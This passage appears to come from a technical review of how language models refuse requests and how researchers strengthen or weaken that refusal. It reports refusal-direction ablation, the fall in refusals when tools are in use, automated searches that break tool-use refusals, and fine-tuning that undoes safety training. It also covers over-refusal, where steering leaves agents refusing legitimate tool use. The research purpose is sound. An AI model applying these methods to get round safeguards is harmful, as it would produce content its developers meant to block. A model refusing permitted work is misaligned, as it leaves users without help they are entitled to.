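Instructions can reduce these refusals in different ways in the two models. Clinicians on the team helped write a protocol instructing the models to acknowledge the distress, check whether the person was safe and help them find support. With the protocol, both models refused less often and had lower activation along the refusal direction.

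The researchers tested whether the fall in activation caused the fall in refusals by lowering the activation without the protocol. In Phi-4-mini, this cut refusals of Reddit posts from 35% to 15%, and reversing the fall while the protocol was in place raised refusals from 1.7% to 10.5%. In Llama-3.1-8B, random shifts of the same size reduced refusals about as much, and reversing the fall didn't restore refusals. The direction controls refusals in both models, but the protocol clearly acts through it only in Phi-4-mini.

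Removing the direction also raised the share of replies with at least one problem in five of six comparisons, according to an AI judge that checked for problems such as ignoring the disclosure or giving wrong information. For Phi-4-mini on the Reddit posts, the share rose from 45% to 71%, compared with 3% under the protocol. Knowing why a model refuses these posts therefore doesn't explain what it would need to answer them well.

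### The same request through a tool

A model that can use software tools receives descriptions of functions, such as one that sends an email, and acts by writing a call to one of them. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* compares refusals in this setting with those in ordinary chat. The researchers kept each model's weights and the wording of the harmful requests the same, and changed only the surrounding instructions and tools. The table shows refusal rates for five of the eight models.

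| Model | Chat | Instructions for an agent, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in prose | Told to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Across all eight models, refusals fell by 15.5–84.4 percentage points between chat and tool use. Instructions to act as an agent had no consistent effect, but making the tools visible lowered the refusal rate in every model. Refusal rates in chat did little to predict the size of the drop. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost equally often in chat, but Gemma refused about eight times as often as Llama when told to use the tool.

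Scoring also differed between the two settings. An AI judge classified the chat replies, while a program searched the tool replies for calls to the harmful function. If the program counted every reply without such a call as a refusal, it would have overcounted refusals, and the true gap would be larger.

The models' activations still distinguished harmful from harmless requests. A harm direction computed in chat ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 76–91% of the time during tool use. However, the harm directions from chat and tool use had a cosine similarity of only 0.22–0.71, compared with 0.94–0.99 for directions computed from two halves of the data from one setting.

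The researchers then looked for feed-forward neurons in four late layers that contributed to the harm signal mainly in one setting. In seven of the eight models, the signal in each setting weakened more when they removed large groups of that setting's neurons than when they removed the other setting's neurons. They found no such consistent split among attention heads.

This is evidence that the model represents harm with partly different neurons in the two settings, but the experiment measured the harm signal, not refusals. The split may also not be specific to harm. Adding tools shifted activations along the harm direction no more than expected from shifts along random directions, so the neurons for other concepts might split too. Repeating the comparison with an unrelated concept would test this.

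In chat, the models refused requests with nearly any reading along the harm direction, but during tool use they refused only above a higher threshold. If the thresholds were 3 in chat and 7 during tool use, a request with a reading of 5 would get a refusal in chat and a function call during tool use. For the third of requests with the lowest readings, refusal rates were 43–98 percentage points lower with tools. This looks like a different balance between the same stages rather than a different mechanism, provided that a given reading means the same thing in both settings.

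Refusals during tool use were also easier to break than refusals of the same requests in chat. The researchers took requests that a model refused in both settings and, in each setting, ran the same automated search for text that would break the refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the search succeeded for 83% of requests with tools and none in chat. In Ministral-3-8B, it succeeded for 100% with tools and 92% in chat.

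### Rules from training and rules from the prompt

A model may refuse because training taught it to or because its system prompt tells it to. The proposal that different components handle these two cases comes from work on mixture-of-experts models. In such a model, each layer can contain many feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one. A component called the router scores the experts for each token, and only the $k$ experts with the highest scores process it:

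$$y = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_e\,\mathrm{FFN}_e(x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream entering the experts, $y$ is their combined output, and $p_e$ is the router's weight for expert $e$.

*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) used this design to estimate how much of the refusal signal comes from the experts. The researchers measured how many harmful requests a model answered when they steered the whole residual stream against refusal, and when they steered only the experts' output in the same layer. Steering only the experts' output reached, on average, 76% of the full edit's rate without a system prompt, and 46% with safety prompts.

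These averages need correcting because they count requests that the unedited model would have answered anyway. Mixtral, for example, answered 46% of the requests without any edit or system prompt. The table gives the results for editing all the active experts in the layer. The figures in brackets are calculated after subtracting the unedited model's answer rate from both the expert edit's rate and the full edit's.

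| Model | No system prompt | Brief safety prompt | Longer safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 87% (85%) | 71% (71%) | 52% (52%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68% (36%) | 31% (23%) | 10% (2%) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 88% (58%) | 62% (39%) | 83% (61%) |

After the correction, the experts' share still falls steadily in GPT-OSS and Mixtral as the safety prompt gets longer. In OLMoE, the share is about the same with the longer prompt as with no safety prompt, but this model refuses so unreliably that its results are only weak evidence about refusal.

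Marbut and colleagues hypothesize that feed-forward layers control the refusals a model learned in training, while attention controls those requested in the system prompt. They say that a direct test would have to isolate the contribution of attention. Their experiment can't do this, because the signal that bypasses the experts carries everything from earlier layers, including the output of earlier experts.

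One of their own results also complicates the hypothesis. With the longer safety prompt, editing a single expert in Mixtral had almost no effect in the layer chosen for the full edit, but editing the best expert they found in any layer reached 94% of the full edit's rate. So at least one expert's output carried a usable refusal signal even when a system prompt asked for refusals. With the brief prompt, the best single-expert edit they found reached only 27%.

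The earlier Llama-2 results fit the hypothesis better, because the model's default system prompt preserved much of its refusal even without the refusal direction. The same prompt did not do this in Qwen, so if there are two pathways, models probably differ in how much they use the second.

The router's choices don't show where refusal happens either. Some experts process harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, and other researchers have called them "safety experts". In Mixtral and OLMoE, steering with directions from these experts worked no better than steering with directions from other experts chosen at random, though it did work better in GPT-OSS. Marbut and colleagues suggest that many of these experts may detect harm without producing the refusal.

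### What a diagnosis should state

A statement such as "Llama-3.1-8B refuses through a single direction" is incomplete. Besides the model's name, a diagnosis should give:

- the reason for refusing, and the pairs of prompts used to isolate it
- the subjects that the prompts cover
- whether the model could see any tools, and what it was told to do with them
- the system prompt, along with any persona or reasoning trace, since these can also change whether a refusal reaches the output
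- what counted as a refusal, and which components the researcher tested

When Phi-4-mini is used in chat without a response protocol, its explicit refusals of posts disclosing suicidal thoughts depend on a direction computed from general harmful requests, but some of its vaguer failures to engage do not depend on it.

A researcher can test whether a diagnosis carries over from condition A to condition B by removing the component found in A and measuring refusals in B. The result needs comparing with the effect of a component found in B itself:

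$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{\text{fall in B after removing A's component}}{\text{fall in B after removing B's own component}}$$

If refusals fall by 30 percentage points in the first case and 40 in the second, the carry-over is 75%. A low value means B needs its own diagnosis. If B's own component has little effect either, the ratio is meaningless, and the researcher hasn't yet found what refusal depends on in B. Nobody can test every combination of subject, tool and system prompt, so it makes sense to start with the conditions in which the intervention will run.

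## Choosing an intervention to fit the mechanism

The comparisons so far mainly address two of the four premises behind diagnosing a model before intervening. Models differ internally, at least in how much they rely on each component, and a diagnosis holds for some new kinds of request but not others.

The other two premises are that diagnosing how a model refuses takes less work than trying every intervention, and that an intervention's effects depend on whether it changes the parts of the model that produce refusal. To test them, we need cases in which researchers tried to make models refuse more reliably, or stop refusing harmless requests, and measured what else changed.

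### What each mechanism suggests

If a single direction controls refusal, the obvious way to strengthen refusal is to steer along that direction. In the many studies that have tested this, it often works, but the model also tends to refuse more harmless requests. Steering only on suspicious prompts should reduce this problem.

If an attention gate triggers refusal, a developer could strengthen the gate's response to harmful requests or train other heads to perform the same function. Chu and colleagues came closest to testing this when they doubled the detection heads in Llama-3-8B. The change worked, but Llama-3-8B was the model where the diagnosis gave the least reason to expect it to, so we can still only infer that it would help in a model with a clear gate.

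If late layers determine the reply, a developer could amplify the components that produce refusals or weaken those that oppose refusal. Kompella and Mahajan tried both in Sarvam-30B. But editing late layers may change only the wording of a refusal, as in Qwen3-4B.

If refusal is spread over many components, changing a few of them should have little effect, so training many weights together may work better. The match between this mechanism and this intervention is also an inference.

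All these suggestions assume that the model recognises the request as harmful. If it doesn't, strengthening its response to harm won't help.

### Conditional steering against editing a circuit

*C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares conditional steering with an edit to selected weights in six Llama and Gemma models. The aim was to make the models refuse five kinds of request: crime planning, hate speech, sexual content, medical questions and legal questions. The last two aren't malicious, but a company may not want its chatbot to answer them.

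Conditional activation steering, or CAST, uses two vectors. While the model reads the prompt, the software compares the activation at an early layer, $h_c$, with a condition vector $c$ that represents the unwanted kind of request. It adds the refusal vector $v$ at later layers only if the two are similar enough:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \cos(h_c, c) > \tau \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

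In Llama-3.1-8B, the check happens at layer 6 and the steering at layers 17–24. The weights don't change, but the software running the model has to support this extra step for every request.

The alternative changes the weights once and needs no special software afterwards. It has two stages. First, the researchers run each harmful prompt twice, once followed by the opening of a refusal, such as "I must politely decline", and once by the opening of a compliant answer. They use integrated gradients to estimate how much each output channel of the feed-forward layers contributes to the difference in the model's predictions, and select the top 15–20% of channels, which contain under 5% of the model's parameters.

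In the second stage, they train one copy of the model to refuse and another to comply, allowing only the selected weights to change. They then add the difference between the copies to the original weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha(\theta^+ - \theta^-)$$

Suppose a selected weight is 0.50 in the original, 0.53 in the refusing copy and 0.49 in the complying one. With $\alpha = 2$, it becomes 0.50 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.58. An unselected weight is the same in both copies, so it doesn't change.

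The table gives results for two of the models. Each cell shows the share of targeted requests the model refused, followed by the share of ordinary harmless requests it refused. Without any intervention, neither model refused more than 1.4% of the harmless requests.

| Targeted requests | Llama-3.1-8B, CAST | Llama-3.1-8B, weight edit | Gemma-3-4B, CAST | Gemma-3-4B, weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
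| Crime | 82%, 2% | 84%, 3% | 78%, 19% | 91%, 3% |
| Hate | 79%, 3% | 84%, 1% | 89%, 15% | 91%, 1% |
| Medical | 45%, 2% | 51%, 11% | 42%, 5% | 52%, 10% |
| Legal | 38%, 3% | 43%, 6% | 45%, 16% | 37%, 11% |
| Sexual | 49%, 2% | 64%, 7% | 60%, 17% | 74%, 3% |

Kasliwal and colleagues tried to compare the methods at matched refusal rates, so that neither would look better just because it refused more, but the rates matched only roughly. For sexual content in Llama-3.2-3B, CAST refused 9.8% of the targeted requests and the weight edit refused 50.4%.

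The paper concludes that the weight edit beats CAST both at refusing targeted requests and at not refusing harmless ones. That is true for three categories of request in Gemma-3-4B. In Llama-3.1-8B, CAST refused fewer targeted requests in every category but also fewer harmless ones in four of the five, so the choice depends on which error matters more.

CAST's failures seem to come from its check rather than from the way the models refuse, so they don't clearly support the claim that different models need different interventions. For crime in Llama-3.2-1B, CAST gave exactly the same results as steering without a condition, with the model refusing 65.4% of targeted and 48.6% of harmless requests, so the check was probably switching the steering on for every request. For sexual content in Llama-3.2-3B, the check seems hardly ever to have switched it on. A better check might fix both cases without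 any knowledge of the refusal mechanism.

### Does it matter which weights change?

In the same study, Kasliwal and colleagues tested more directly whether locating refusal helps, by training an edit that could change all the feed-forward output weights instead of only the selected ones. On average over the five categories, Llama-3.1-8B refused 65% of targeted requests with either edit. It refused 5.6% of harmless requests with the selective edit and 8.3% with the unselective one.

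This gain is modest and comes mostly from one category. Selecting the weights cut refusals of harmless requests from 15.4% to 2.6% for crime, but raised them from 3.8% to 7.2% for sexual content. Gemma-3-4B refused 3 percentage points more of the targeted requests on average after the selective edit than after the other edit, and refused harmless requests at about the same rate. The selection may not explain all of the gain, because the selective edit also used 8 passes through the training data and the other used 25.

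In another control, the researchers edited the channels that had scored lowest. With the same training and strength, editing the top channels raised refusals of targeted requests by 20 points more than editing the bottom ones in Llama-3.1-8B, but by only about 4 points more in Gemma-3-4B. Even in Llama, editing the bottom channels raised refusals of crime requests from 42% to 65%, with almost no extra refusals of harmless requests. A stronger edit to the bottom channels might have done as well as the selective one. These results suggest that location matters somewhat in Llama-3.1-8B and little in Gemma-3-4B, but they come from a single training run per condition.

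The selected channels may not all belong to the refusal mechanism either. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were mostly in layers 1–6 and the last layer. One of the two runs used to find them had a refusing opening and the other a complying one, and early layers would respond to the difference in wording whether or not they are involved in refusal.

An edit aimed at crime also affected other subjects. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 75% to 95% on SORRY-Bench, a test with 44 categories of unsafe request. This suggests that different subjects largely share a refusal mechanism, which is useful if the developer wants more refusals everywhere. But the developer can't assume that an edit for crime won't change how the model responds to legal questions.

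### Training recognition and refusal to rise together

When a model recognises harm but doesn't refuse, the fault is in the link between recognition and refusal. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to correct this. They first measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, as each model read the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of its reply.

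Adversarial prompts that gave the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Prompts that reworded the request lowered the harmfulness signal instead, and prompts that disguised it as code lowered both. With persona and reworded prompts, the harmfulness signal was strong once the model was writing its harmful reply, so the researchers trained both stages.

Their method, HARC, penalises a harmful prompt whenever its activations don't point far enough along either direction:

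$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosines between the activations and the two directions, and $m$ is the target. If $m$ were 0.5, a harmful prompt with a harmfulness cosine of 0.6 and a refusal cosine of 0.1 would get a penalty of 0 + 0.4, which training could reduce only by raising the refusal cosine. On harmless prompts, the penalty is the sum of the positive cosines. A third term penalises changes to the model's replies on harmless prompts, and a fourth rewards explicit refusals of harmful ones.

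The formula raises harmfulness and refusal separately on harmful prompts and lowers each on harmless ones, without making refusal depend on harmfulness. Chua and colleagues describe this as coupling the directions, but they acknowledge that any coupling arises indirectly during training.

HARC includes a diagnostic step that selects which layers to train. It scores every layer, favouring those where the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular and each direction stays similar between prompt and reply. It then trains up to four of the highest-scoring layers, which were layers 25–28 in Llama and 21–24 in Qwen. The scoring rule needed no adjustment between models.

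The table shows how often the models gave harmful replies to adversarial prompts, averaged over four kinds of prompt, and how often they refused prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look unsafe.

| Intervention | Llama, harmful replies | Llama, harmless refused | Qwen, harmful replies | Qwen, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
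| Preference training | 6.7% | 48.8% | 32.4% | 16.5% |
| CAST | 35.5% | 28.3% | 58.9% | 12.6% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |
| HARC and preference training | 1.5% | 10.0% | 26.0% | 5.7% |

HARC made both models refuse more adversarial prompts and fewer harmless ones, while their average scores on tests of general ability stayed about the same. No other method in the table did all of this in both models on its own.

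With CAST, Llama-3.1-8B refused 28% of XSTest prompts, compared with at most 3% of ordinary harmless prompts in the study by Kasliwal and colleagues. The settings may differ, but a likely reason for the gap is that XSTest's harmless prompts are harder.

HARC helped little with requests disguised as code. Llama gave harmful replies to these requests 35% of the time before HARC and 29% after it, while the rates for the other three kinds of request fell to 6% or less. Requests disguised as code barely activate either direction, so HARC has little to strengthen. The measurements of the two directions therefore fit where HARC worked and where it didn't, which is some of the best evidence that a diagnosis can indicate what an intervention will fix.

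Knowing the mechanism helps less in choosing what to do instead. Preference training cut the rate of harmful replies to the disguised requests to 16% in Llama but left it at 40% in Qwen. Combining preference training with HARC improved the average result in Llama but worsened it in Qwen. Even models with the same two directions can respond differently to the same combination, so a developer has to test it in each model.

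HARC's protection is also easy to lose. Further fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid it, and Chua and colleagues attribute this to how narrow the change is.

### Does retraining need a diagnosis?

Plain fine-tuning cut harmful replies in Llama from 43% to 16%. This partly supports the view that developers can retrain a model without this analysis, because training adjusts whichever weights improve the replies and nobody has to know where they are.

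It also more than doubled refusals of harmless XSTest prompts. Plain fine-tuning and HARC used the same training examples, so the data alone can't explain the difference. But unlike plain fine-tuning, HARC had a term that protected replies to harmless prompts. That term requires no knowledge of the refusal mechanism and may account for part of HARC's advantage.

Kasliwal and colleagues report the worst result for retraining. They fine-tuned models only on examples of refusal, and the models then refused 93–100% of the targeted requests but also 19–99% of the harmless ones. This is weak evidence for diagnosing the mechanism first, because there is an obvious remedy, which is to add examples of harmless requests with helpful answers.

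*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examines why even correctly labelled examples may not be enough. In the chat version of Llama-2-7B, harmful requests and harmless ones that look risky were easy to tell apart at layer 13 but overlapped more in deeper layers. This fits earlier evidence that over-refusal often happens after the model has correctly classified a request as harmless.

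They also compared gradients, which show how each training example would change the weights. The gradients from harmful examples were similar to one another and lay mostly along a few directions. They were closer to the gradients for *refusing* the risky-looking harmless requests than to those for answering them. Training on harmful requests can therefore push the model towards refusing harmless ones, even if every label is correct.

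Their method, GOAL, removes the shared part from the gradient $g$ of each harmless request that the model tends to refuse:

$$\tilde g = g - Pg$$

$P$ projects a gradient onto the few directions that dominate training on harmful requests. If the only such direction were the first of two coordinates, subtracting this projection from a gradient of (3, 4) would leave (0, 4). The model would still learn to answer the request, but the update would no longer change the weights along the direction that refusal training uses. GOAL also trains the model to separate the two kinds of request in its activations, and it changes only selected layers.

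Chen and colleagues report that GOAL reduced over-refusal by 14% in the best case relative to the next-best method, with slightly better safety.

Retraining can work without a diagnosis, but a diagnosis can help a developer choose the examples, the layers and the form of the update. GOAL required information about how training on one kind of request affects another, not about whether the model has a gate or late neurons that suppress compliance. None of the tests for the three mechanisms measures that effect.

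### What it costs to strengthen a refusal

Sarvam-30B provides the clearest comparison of different edits to one model. In its last layer, the experts push towards refusal and the attention pushes against it. Kompella and Mahajan call them the writer and the opposer. They changed each one and counted the harmful prompts that the model had answered before the change but refused after it.

They measured the damage to the model as perplexity on ordinary text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next word. A value of 1 in the table means the same perplexity as the unmodified model.

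| Edit | Harmful prompts newly refused | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the last layer's attention output | 54% | 1.09 |
| Cut that output to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Double the last layer's expert output | 50% | 2.16 |
| Triple the output of the expert that handles every token | 0% | 23.7 |
| Edit eight attention heads | 3% | 1.01 |
| Remove four attention heads | 0% | 0.94 |

Halving the attention output was effective and had few side effects, causing the model to refuse only 1 of 35 harmless prompts. Doubling the experts' output produced a similar number of refusals, but it degraded the replies, and the figure comes from only six prompts. Editing individual heads had no useful effect compared with the unmodified model, which refused 3% on the same measure. But most replies in that test ended before the model had committed to an answer, so the test may have missed some effect.

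The attribution identified the right layer and sign but was a poor guide to how much damage each edit would do. The estimated increase in the refusing score was about 4.5 for halving attention and 9.5 for doubling the experts, but halving attention worked at least as well and did much less damage. Cutting attention to a quarter had an estimated increase of 6.7, yet it produced fewer refusals than halving it. The prompt sets varied between edits, so small differences mean little, but the differences in perplexity are large.

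In Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, the researchers again found a late writer and an opposer of equal estimated strength. Weakening the opposer left perplexity unchanged, but they give no refusal rate for this edit, so it isn't clear whether the repair works there too. Amplifying the writers raised refusals by 24 points to 59%, with a relative perplexity of 1.20, and stronger amplification broke the model. So a similar arrangement of components didn't guarantee a similar response to intervention.

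### Why not try several and keep the best?

Kompella and Mahajan found the efficient edit by trying several. If a developer has to try the interventions anyway, diagnosing the mechanism first looks like an extra step.

Counting refusals would have been a poor way to choose an intervention. Halving attention and doubling the experts would have scored almost the same, at 54% and 50%. The count also wouldn't show whether a model had started making up facts after an edit, as Qwen3-8B did, or had only changed its stock phrases.

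But this reply is a stronger argument for better measurement than for diagnosis. A developer who tries six edits, reads the model's responses and measures perplexity will find the best of the six without knowing how the model refuses. A diagnosis shortens the list of edits to try. Weakening attention in the last layer isn't an obvious way to strengthen refusal, and there would have been little reason to include it without the attribution.

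A diagnosis can also explain why an intervention succeeds, which can reveal that the intervention solved the wrong problem. Software agents provide an example.

### Steering an agent that can use tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote matched versions of each request for chat and for a setting with software tools, such as tools for placing a trade or retrieving a patient's record. A program flagged a tool call as unsafe if it broke one of 20 rules, for example by leaving out a required authorisation. When a model had refused a harmful request in chat, the version with tools still led to an unsafe call 10–52% of the time.

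The researchers computed a refusal direction from the chat prompts. When tools were available, activation along this direction fell in four of the five models, and in all five, lower activation predicted unsafe tool calls fairly well. Steering along the direction therefore seemed like a natural fix.

The table shows the results, along with an ablation test of the direction in chat. Percentages with arrows compare rates before and after the intervention, and tool-call rates are shares of prompts.

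| Model | Chat refusals when the direction is removed | Unsafe calls when steered | Benign tool use when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49% → 33% | Nearly all stop | Falls by 87–90% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71% → 59% | Nearly all stop | Falls by 87–90% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 66% → 100% | 12% → 4% | Falls by 82% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78% → 94% | 54% → 24% | 66% → 48% |
| Command-R-7B, gentle steering | 68% → 33% | 12% → 4% | Little change |

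The steering made the Mistral, Llama and Gemma agents nearly useless, because they stopped making most of the calls that users legitimately wanted. It would still look like a success if scored only on unsafe calls. Qwen lost fewer legitimate calls, but stronger steering turned half of its output into nonsense.

Gentler steering was more promising. Steering Mistral at low strength reduced unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of prompts without reducing benign tool use. Command-R's unsafe calls fell by two-thirds, but its refusals of benign requests rose from 3% to 18%.

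Gupta and colleagues explained the pattern using activation patching, restoring the activation along the direction to its level in chat. This stopped 13–34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the model made no call at all. Of the calls the models still made, 80–96% were unsafe. The direction mainly affects *whether* a model acts, not how safely it acts, so steering along it is unlikely to teach an agent to make the safe version of a call, however strong the steering. Diagnosing this first would save effort by ruling out the intervention for that purpose.

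The ablation test was a less useful guide. Removing the direction raised refusals in Qwen and Gemma, although removing a refusal direction should lower them. A developer following the eight-step procedure would have stopped at that result, but steering worked better in Qwen than in Mistral or Llama, where ablation had the expected effect. Poor directions may explain this, because only Command-R's passed the standard check that removing it barely changes the output on harmless prompts. Command-R also had one of the better results with gentle steering, but one model isn't enough to establish that the check predicts success.

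Adding explicit safety instructions to the system prompt is a much simpler intervention, and it worked well in some models. It reduced unsafe calls on requests the model had refused in chat from 37% to 11% in Llama, from 25% to 3% in Gemma, from 63% to 39% in Qwen, and only from 25% to 23% in Mistral. A developer can try this in minutes without access to the model's activations. It still requires the same check on benign tool use, because instructions can also make an agent overcautious.

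### How much of the argument survives

Whether diagnosing the mechanism first saves time depends on the alternative. The neuron pipeline of Liu and colleagues takes only minutes on a small model, but testing several steering strengths or system prompts might also take only minutes. Diagnosis is optional for quick, reversible interventions like these. It is easier to justify before a long training run, or when the developer must choose among thousands of possible components to edit.

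Some evidence supports the premise that an intervention's effects depend on where it acts, but less than the premise's supporters suggest. In Sarvam-30B, edits to different parts of the same layer had very different side effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the selected channels was somewhat better than editing all of them. In Gemma-3-4B, the choice of channels made little difference, so knowing where refusal happens would have helped little.

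These studies provide the least evidence on whether a diagnosis helps in choosing an intervention. None of the four cases diagnoses several models, predicts the best intervention for each, and compares the results with one generic intervention used on all of them. Kasliwal and colleagues come closest by comparing selected with unselected weights, but they use the same kind of intervention in every model. HARC is some evidence against needing a different intervention for each model, because one recipe worked in both Llama and Qwen, as long as the layers were selected separately for each.

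A proper comparison would test a generic intervention against one chosen after diagnosis, using models from several families. Both approaches would get the same computing budget, including any used for diagnosis. The researchers would record their predictions before trying any intervention, then measure refusals, over-refusal and general ability on new prompts. If the generic intervention did as well, diagnosis would still be useful for science but not for choosing an intervention.

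The evidence so far supports Kompella and Mahajan's advice to measure the available levers in each model before editing it, but not Liu and colleagues' stronger claim that a ratio from the last layer predicts the right kind of intervention. Finding which stage fails also seems more useful than assigning the model to one of three classes. HARC helped when the model had a harm signal and did little when it had almost none, and neither result required knowing whether the model had a gate.

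### A decision table

In the table, "tested" means that researchers have tried the intervention on a model with the stated finding, but not necessarily shown that it is better than the alternatives. "Inferred" means that the match follows from the mechanism but researchers haven't tested it in this way.

| What the diagnosis finds | Intervention to try first | Status | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
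| One direction controls refusal, and the model refuses too little | Steering along it, switched on only for suspicious prompts | Tested, with mixed results; the detector often fails | Harmless prompts that look unsafe |
| The model recognises harm but doesn't refuse | Training that strengthens harmfulness and refusal signals together, as in HARC | Tested in Llama and Qwen | Whether later fine-tuning undoes it |
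| The model doesn't recognise the harm | Training on examples of that kind of request | Inferred from HARC's weak effect on disguised requests | Whether recognition improves on new examples |
| An attention gate responds too weakly | Strengthening detection heads, or training more heads to share the job | Inferred; tested only in a model without a clear gate | Complete replies, and backups in other heads |
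| A late component opposes refusal | Weakening it moderately | Tested in Sarvam-30B; effect on refusals unknown in Qwen3-30B-A3B | Perplexity at several strengths |
| Late neurons write the refusal, but the model still refuses too little | A small increase in their output | Inferred for dense models; costly in Sarvam-30B | Whether the model withholds help or only changes its wording |
| Refusal is spread over many components | Fine-tuning many weights, with harmless examples included | Inferred | Over-refusal and general ability |
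| The model recognises a request as harmless but refuses it | Training that separates harmless updates from refusal updates, as in GOAL | Tested as a training method; the match is inferred | Refusal of harmful requests |
| Refusal weakens when the model has tools | Safety instructions, then gentle steering if they aren't enough | Tested in five models, with uneven results | Benign tool calls, and the safety of the calls that remain |
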